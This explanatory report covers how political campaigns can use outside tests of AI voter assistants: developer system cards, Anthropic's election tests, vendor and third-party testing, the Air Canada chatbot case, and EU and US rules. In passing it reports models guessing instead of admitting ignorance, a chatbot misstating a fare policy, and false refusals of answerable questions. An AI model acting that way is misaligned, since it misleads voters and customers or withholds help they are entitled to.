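A campaign that can't spare 200 hours for testing, or even 39, will look for tests others have already run. Developers publish results for their models, some vendors test their products, and specialist firms test applications for a fee. These results help a campaign choose a product and can replace some of its own test questions. But they rarely cover the answers the assistant gives from the campaign's own documents, and voters will blame the candidate for a mistake, whoever ran the test.

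### System cards and benchmarks

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a report called a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its known faults and the tests that revealed them. Independent firms also publish benchmark scores. The people who ran these tests haven't seen the candidate's position papers or the vendor's instructions, so their results can't show how often the assistant will misstate her housing policy.

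Someone else's tests can still help the campaign choose a model, if it picks a measure close to its own problem. The assistant should admit that it doesn't know when voters ask about things the documents don't cover. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something similar. It takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and reports the share on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

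This rate excludes the questions a model got right, so it differs from the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and gives false answers to 60 per cent of the rest, while another answers 40 per cent correctly and gives false answers to 5 per cent of the rest. The first gives false answers to 18 per cent of all questions, and the second to 3 per cent. The first model answers far more questions correctly, but an assistant that works from approved documents needs little general knowledge, so a campaign would probably prefer the second.

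The ranking could change once a vendor adds documents and instructions. A campaign comparing three products can test each with 20 questions whose answers aren't in any position paper, which takes about two hours.

### What Anthropic checks before an election

Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic wrote about testing its models for election misuse, misinformation and bias as early as February 2024. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the tests the company ran before the American midterms. The main test used 300 harmful requests, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent, or all but about one. Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which somebody works step by step towards an influence operation,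 a coordinated attempt to manipulate opinion with fake people or content. In these, Opus responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 90 per cent.

These tests measure whether Claude will help people who want to deceive voters. The campaign has more reason to worry that a voter will ask an honest question and get a wrong date. The test closest to that concern used more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings, and checked whether Claude searched the web before answering. Opus searched 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 95 per cent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the answers were right. Six months later, Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, in the study whose method Anthropic disputes. Both sets of results can be accurate, because a model can refuse every request for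 disinformation, search the web, and still give a wrong deadline.

Developers also have their own reasons for testing some subjects more than others. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presented an automated test of how evenly six models treat opposing political views. Fortune reports that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology, and that an executive order had barred federal agencies from buying AI that puts ideology before truthfulness. In the 2026 version of the test, Opus scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 96. Anthropic has published the questions, so a court or a city could use them to check whether its own instructions have introduced a slant. A high score for even-handedness is of very little use to a political campaign, which wants its assistant to take the candidate's side.

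Some of Anthropic's safeguards also belong to its own chat product and do not come with the model:

| Safeguard | Does it reach voters who text a campaign's assistant? |
|---|---|
| Training in political even-handedness | Yes, though the vendor's instructions may outweigh it |
| Instructions on neutrality in the system prompt | No, Anthropic adds them on Claude.ai |
| A banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide | No, it appears on Claude.ai |
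| Web search | Only if the vendor switches it on |
| Software that detects breaches of Anthropic's rules | Probably, but it looks for misuse and not for wrong dates |

### Tests by the vendor

A vendor sells similar software to many campaigns, so one thorough test can serve them all. Suppose ten campaigns use the same guardrail for voting questions. The vendor tests it with 3,000 varied messages, and the guardrail catches them all, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 0.1 per cent. At two minutes a message, the test takes 100 hours, or ten per campaign. A campaign testing alone for ten hours could check only 300 messages, and if the guardrail caught them all, the upper limit would be 1 per cent.

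A vendor loses sales if its product fails, and it chooses the questions, scores the answers and decides which results to show. A campaign can check for bias without repeating the whole test by asking for every question, answer and verdict, picking 100 at random and scoring them with its own rubric. The scoring takes one person a little over three hours. If the vendor reported a failure rate of 1 per cent and the campaign finds five failures, the difference is very unlikely to be luck, because a true rate of 1 per cent would produce five or more failures in only about one such sample in 300. The vendor's rubric is probably more lenient, or its raters missed failures. If the vendor won't hand over the answers, the campaign should give the figure no more weight than an advertisement.

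If the two sets of scores agree, the campaign can leave out questions whose answers don't depend on its documents. Dropping the 50 off-topic messages from the test set would save about 14 of the 203 hours. Most of the other questions are about what this candidate believes or how voting works in her district, and the correct answers to those are different for the vendor's other customers.

### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

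A specialist firm has less to gain from a good result than a vendor does, though it wants to be hired again. The largest public trial of this arrangement is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, which matched the 17 organisations and 16 testing firms mentioned at the start. The rules required a tester from outside the organisation that had built or deployed the application. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport's assistant for travellers and a road safety chatbot for the public. Five came from vendors that planned to sell them to other businesses. Testing a vendor's product in this way would suit small campaigns well, since the vendor pays for the test and every customer can ask to see the results.

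Most of the testing firms combined several methods. According to AI Verify Foundation, testers used simulations of unusual users or situations on ten applications, questions written for the specific application on nine, and red teaming on seven. They used LLM judges on 14 applications and human reviewers on 13. At Changi Airport, one firm invented types of traveller and had a model write many messages for them, while another produced thousands of hostile messages. The airport also counted false refusals, which are questions its assistant declined but should have answered.

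Most tests used a few hundred cases. Many took 50 to 100 hours in total, including the deploying organisation's own time, over two to four weeks. The invented campaign's budget of 203 hours is at least twice as much, but it includes fixing faults and testing again, and the pilot tested only selected risks.

Thirteen of the 17 projects reported difficulty finding good test questions, and hiring a specialist did not solve the problem. For the road safety chatbot, the testing firm had a model write questions from the chatbot's source document. This is quick, but the document will nearly always contain the answers to such questions, so they reveal little about what the chatbot does when the document has no answer.

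The deploying organisations' own experts still had to choose the risks, approve the measures and interpret the results, and the foundation found that people underestimated how much of the experts' time this would take. These tasks require knowledge of how the output will be used. For example, a summary of a colonoscopy report may include nearly every fact and still be useless if it leaves out the number of polyps. Similarly, an outside firm can't know which of the candidate's promises she would least like to see misquoted.

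The choice of measure can hide the fault that a campaign fears. Testers often score "faithfulness", or how well an answer fits its source documents. The foundation warns that this can mean either that the documents support the answer or that they don't contradict it. If the assistant promises a voter a rent freeze and no position paper mentions rent, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

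Specialists can also get the numbers wrong. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. But 10,000 independent prompts give only about a 63 per cent chance of seeing such a failure, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000. A campaign that receives a test report should redo this calculation before relying on a claim about rare faults.

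The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows that outside testing is practical but not whether it improved the applications. One of the pilot's aims was to help create a market for testing firms, which may have biased its conclusions. The programme has continued since July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to the OECD. A campaign with five weeks left is unlikely to join, but its vendor could join between elections.

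### A test set shared by many campaigns

An election office or a state party could write the questions about voting once for every campaign to use. The main benefit would be better notes on what a correct answer contains, because officials know the exceptions that others forget, such as Nevada's same-day registration, which four of five models left out in 2024. The time saved would be modest, since 60 questions take five hours to write at five minutes each, and each campaign would still have to score its own assistant's answers.

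A shared set of questions loses its value if vendors can prepare for it. The office could publish half of the questions as a guide and keep the other half secret, using them to test each product that campaigns in the state use. A party could also keep a list of the faults its candidates' AI assistants have shown, so that this knowledge isn't lost when campaign staff leave after the election.

General checklists are a weaker substitute. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks in Singapore's voluntary Starter Kit: fabrication, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to attack. All four matter to a campaign, but an assistant could pass tests for all of them and still give two voters opposite answers about bus fares.

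### Who answers for a failure?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date of their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating this policy.

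Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

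The case is famous but quite narrow. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, so it may not have been generative AI. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and based the damages on the difference between two fares. A voter doesn't buy anything from a campaign, and a lost vote has no price from which to calculate damages. Someone who misses a registration deadline because of a campaign's assistant may therefore have no claim for money, even though the harm is arguably worse. A donor who gave money because of an invented promise would be closer to Moffatt's position.

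Two parts of the reasoning in the Air Canada case probably apply more widely. First, a link to the correct information did not protect the airline, which should worry any organisation that relies on a disclaimer, as New York did with MyCity. Second, the airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. An organisation could show such care with a dated test record that includes a pass mark and a list of the faults that staff fixed. A vendor's test might help too, but the organisation would have to explain why it had trusted that test.

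### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under point 8(b) of its Annex III, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, these include AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The Act makes an exception for systems whose output people do not encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples:

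| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that talks with voters to win support for a candidate | Yes |
| A tool that recommends a party on the basis of a voter's views | Yes |
| A tool that drafts slogans for the party to review and deliver | No |
| A tool that schedules rallies and assigns party members to them | No |
| An election authority's neutral chatbot about when and where to vote | No |

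The classification depends on the system's purpose, so it does not always match the harm an error could do. A wrong polling time from the election authority's chatbot could cause more people to miss their vote than a bad argument from a candidate's chatbot. The Commission's detailed guidelines were still a draft when the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* analysed them, with the final version due by the end of 2026. Under the draft, it makes no difference who deploys the system, so an outside group like Defend Our Courts would have the same duties in Europe as the candidate's own campaign.

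Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises those duties, which are in Article 26. The deploying organisation has to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, look after the quality of its data, and monitor the system. If a risk appears, it has to inform those concerned and suspend use. The list does not include a test before launch, which the Act assigns to the "provider". This is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, which here would be the vendor. However, under Article 25 an organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system can become its provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. A European campaign that presents an assistant under the candidate's name should ask a lawyer about this.

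The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Transparency duties have generally applied since August 2026, according to Steptoe. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* also describes a voluntary code under which deploying organisations promise to label deepfakes and some AI-written text clearly. Voters can learn from a label that software wrote an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. For now, the Act does not require a campaign to test its assistant.

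### What the US government requires of itself

Federal agencies in the United States must test some AI before using it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set this rule in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The rule covers "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency that can't inspect the model must test it another way. OMB suggests sending questions to the service and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

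OMB therefore accepts the kind of test a campaign can run from a phone. It also advises agencies to make sure vendors do not train their systems on the test data. A campaign could easily meet two of its other requirements. Someone who did not work on the system has to review the assessment of its effects, and a named person has to sign to accept the risk. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part.

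Agencies have followed the memorandum unevenly. FedScoop asked 28 of them about the 3 April 2026 deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had put every required practice in place. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as "not high-impact", which exempted them. Any organisation that decides which of its own systems need testing can reduce the number in the same way.

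M-25-21 does not apply to political campaigns, and no US federal law appears to require a campaign to test an AI assistant before voters use it. States have their own rules on AI in elections, which the campaign's lawyer should check.

### Developers' rules can end a project

A developer can stop a campaign's assistant faster than a court can. In January 2024, days before the New Hampshire primary, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had suspended the account of Delphi, which had built a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A political action committee that supported Phillips had commissioned it. OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited using its models for political campaigning or to imitate people without their consent. Good test results would not have kept the chatbot running, because OpenAI acted against the vendor's account.

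Some of the rules have since become more permissive. Anthropic now tests whether Claude fulfils legitimate election requests, including requests to write campaign content. The company still prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, and misleading information about how to vote. Tech Policy Press found notable similarities between OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for the 2026 midterms, so a vendor that breaks one company's rules may not be much safer with the other.

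It is doubtful whether a vendor's assistant may hold live conversations with voters, because both companies restrict automated campaign messages. The vendor might argue that its assistant only answers people who chose to reply to a text from a person. The developer decides whether to accept that argument, and may not decide until a journalist asks about the product in October. The campaign should get a written statement from the vendor that names the model and confirms that the developer permits this use, preferably with the developer's own approval attached. A vendor that runs an open model on its own servers can't lose access this way, but the model's licence may also set conditions.

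The vendor should also name a replacement model in advance. Two raters would need about seven hours between them to score the replacement's answers to 100 of the test questions, including all 60 on voting, with each question asked once. Without that test, a campaign whose vendor loses its account in the last week has to choose between an untested model and no assistant.
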